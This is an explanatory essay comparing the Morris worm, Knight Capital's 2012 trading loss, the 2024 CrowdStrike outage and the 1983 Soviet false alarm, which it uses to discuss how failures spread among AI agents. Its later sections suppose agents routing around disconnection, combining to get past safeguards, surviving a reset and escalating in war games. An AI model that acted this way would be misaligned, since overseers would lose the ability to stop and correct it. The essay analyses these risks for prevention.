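Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show how poor security was on the early internet. On 2 November 1988 he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in his case, explains how it went wrong. Morris meant the worm to spread widely but use little computing time, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy. He worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

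Morris had badly underestimated how often the copies would check whether a computer already had the worm. Suppose every computer on a network has the worm and each copy checks seven times an hour. Each copy then makes at least one more every hour, so the total at least doubles. After six hours, the average computer is running at least 64 copies and can do little else.

GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traces the worm's spread. The first reports came at nine in the evening, and by early morning the worm had infected thousands of computers. It spread so fast because many machines ran related versions of one operating system that had the same flaws. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet, is an extrapolation from one university. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was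 more accurate, and estimated the total loss at between $100,000 and $10 million.

Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, which also made it harder to receive fixes. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. University experts developed fixes within about a day, and most sites were clear of the worm after two days. GAO found that no organisation was responsible for coordinating the response, and that some users didn't know whom to tell.

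Morris intended the break-ins but not the crashes, so by the definitions used for AI agents he was reckless. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction on similar grounds, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to break in but not that he meant to do damage.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. Its collapse began when a technician installing new trading software missed one of eight servers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes what followed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

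The eighth server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers had moved the function that this program relied on to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the program since. The new software reused the signal that had once activated the old program. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, customers' orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, and the old program started buying and selling with no way to detect when the orders were complete.

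Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw a huge position building up as soon as trading opened, but the monitoring tool couldn't block orders, and Knight had no written rules for when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old program on those servers too.

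The SEC also criticised Knight's response to an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a file describing new kinds of attack to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this kind of file specified 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. The new file required the twenty-first, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

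The mismatch had existed since February. It survived development tests, a stress test and several earlier releases because they all used a setting that accepted any value in the twenty-first place, so the software never had to read that value. An automatic checker then approved the July file because it was also built on the assumption that there were 21 values. Several checks are much less useful if they miss the same faults. Three checks that each miss 10% of faults will together let through one fault in a thousand if they are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same ones.

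CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had been affected. This was less than 1% of the total, but it included computers at many organisations that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* detected disruption to nearly 1,100 services at 759 American hospitals. More than half of these services were not clinical or could not be classified, and the figures don't show how many patients were harmed. An early estimate by the insurance firm Parametrix, *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), covers only the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

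Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't fix those that had already crashed. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to repair them one at a time unless they could automate the job. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines that usually ran CrowdStrike's software were back online.

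At the time, customers could delay new versions of the main program but not these smaller files. CrowdStrike now releases the files in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, the file might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

But a staged rollout helps only if each stage puts the new software to real use. Knight also installed its software in stages over several days, but the trading programme it was for did not begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages were unlikely to reveal the fault.

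### The Soviet false alarm, 1983

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Relations were extremely tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks before. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He judged the alarm to be false. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

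According to Physics Today, Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing unusual. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes radars and satellites as the system's two main components. Sunlight on clouds could cause false alarms from the satellites but not from the radars, so the radars could be used to check a satellite warning.

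Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. He had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors could have waited for radar confirmation. But he believed that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack. The false alarm caused no known damage, and we can only guess what would have happened if a less sceptical officer had reported it as an attack.

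### How a local fault spreads

The four cases differ in how much the affected systems had in common, and in whether anyone could stop the failure in time.

| Case | What the systems had in common | What happened faster than people could react | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Related software with the same flaws | Copying between computers | Sites disconnected and installed repairs |
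| Knight Capital | One signal, with different meanings on different servers | Trading | Staff stopped the orders after 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike | The same faulty file | Delivery and crashes | CrowdStrike withdrew the file, then staff repaired machines |
| Soviet false alarm | Little, since radar worked independently | The alarm, but not the response | Petrov's judgement, with radar as a check |

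CrowdStrike's outage began as what engineers call a common-cause failure, because the same file crashed each computer separately. It became a cascade, in which one failure causes another, when the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines that depended on those computers. Releasing updates in stages limits a common-cause failure. Limiting a cascade requires barriers between systems, or a way to keep working when one of them stops.

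The harm from delay also varies between accidents. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so stopping after five minutes would have saved it around $400 million if the losses came at a steady rate. If a worm doubles every hour, each hour of delay doubles the number of copies to remove. If a file crashes computers on arrival, a faster response helps only the machines that haven't yet received it.

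People also need the authority and the means to stop a system locally. The carrier's junior sailor has both. Knight's staff could disconnect from the market but had no rule for when to do so, and CrowdStrike's customers couldn't refuse the file. None of these failures needed any planning to continue once it had started, which makes them easier cases under the four questions about catastrophes.

Automation tends to remove the slack that stops accidents from spreading. The SEC warned that, without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. The same could happen in offices. When a clerk takes a day to pass a mistaken order to a supplier, someone has time to notice the mistake. That time disappears if one company's agent passes the order to another's within seconds, and the two companies unintentionally become tightly coupled.

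### What AI agents change

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that errors can spread through networks of agents, and that agents built on the same few models may fail in the same way at the same time. A fault in a widely used model could therefore cause many failures at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did, but among agents doing many different jobs.

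Agents that share a fault would all fail at once only if they met its trigger at about the same time, as they might after a model update, a sudden fall in the markets or a message passed between them. Even then, copies of a model don't always react identically, as Hägele and colleagues found when they gave models the same task repeatedly. But a catastrophe wouldn't require every copy to fail. CrowdStrike's faulty file caused widespread disruption even though it reached less than 1% of Windows computers.

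Using different models reduces the chance that everything fails together. Suppose that each model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and ten power companies all use the same one. There is a 1% chance that all ten fail. If each company uses a different model and the flaws are independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that all of them do. The same number of companies fail on average either way, but the second arrangement is far better for preventing a catastrophe because the remaining companies can help. In practice, models from different developers may share training data and methods, so their flaws wouldn't be fully independent.

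Agents might also work around whatever is supposed to stop them. Knight's old program kept trading because nobody had switched it off, but it couldn't have looked for another connection to the market if someone had disconnected it. An agent trying to finish a task might treat a lost connection as an obstacle to get past. Hammond and colleagues add that agents with different abilities could together get past safeguards that would stop any one of them.

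The Morris worm is a small early example of this danger. Morris guessed how programmers might try to stop his worm and added a rule to get around it, and that rule caused most of the damage. He had to think of it in advance, whereas an agent could invent something similar during an incident. The events before the 2026 attack on Hugging Face are weaker evidence. New agents soon recreated the message board that OpenAI's server rebuild had erased. They weren't resisting a shutdown, but the problem survived a reset that would have ended an ordinary software fault.

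In other ways, agents may be easier to stop than older software. They take seconds or minutes over each step, while Knight's router sent thousands of orders a second. The break-in at Hugging Face took hours, so OpenAI would have had time to intervene if it had known. Agents could also help prevent accidents. An agent that read Knight's 97 emails might have connected them with the new software before the market opened. Giving an agent Petrov's job would be riskier, given how readily models escalated in Payne's war games.

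### How far the comparison goes

These four cases are a poor guide to how often accidents happen. They are famous because they were large or nearly so, and they leave out the far more numerous faulty updates and mistaken orders that people caught early. The surviving records are also biased in the opposite direction. They may make containment look more dependable than it is, because nobody would have been in a position to write the history of a false alarm that ended in full nuclear war.

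Of the four accidents, only the false alarm may have come close to causing mass death or societal breakdown. The others ended after minutes or days, partly because the damage was reversible. Experts told GAO that a few changes to the Morris worm could have made it erase files or secretly alter them for weeks. The worm would have spread in the same way, but restarting the computers would not have been enough to recover.

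None of this software pursued a goal as an AI agent does. The investigators could reconstruct each failure from code and records, and once they understood a fault, they could remove it. CrowdStrike could add a check for the missing value and say that this exact failure would not happen again. Nobody can yet make such a precise correction to a model's tendency to cross boundaries.
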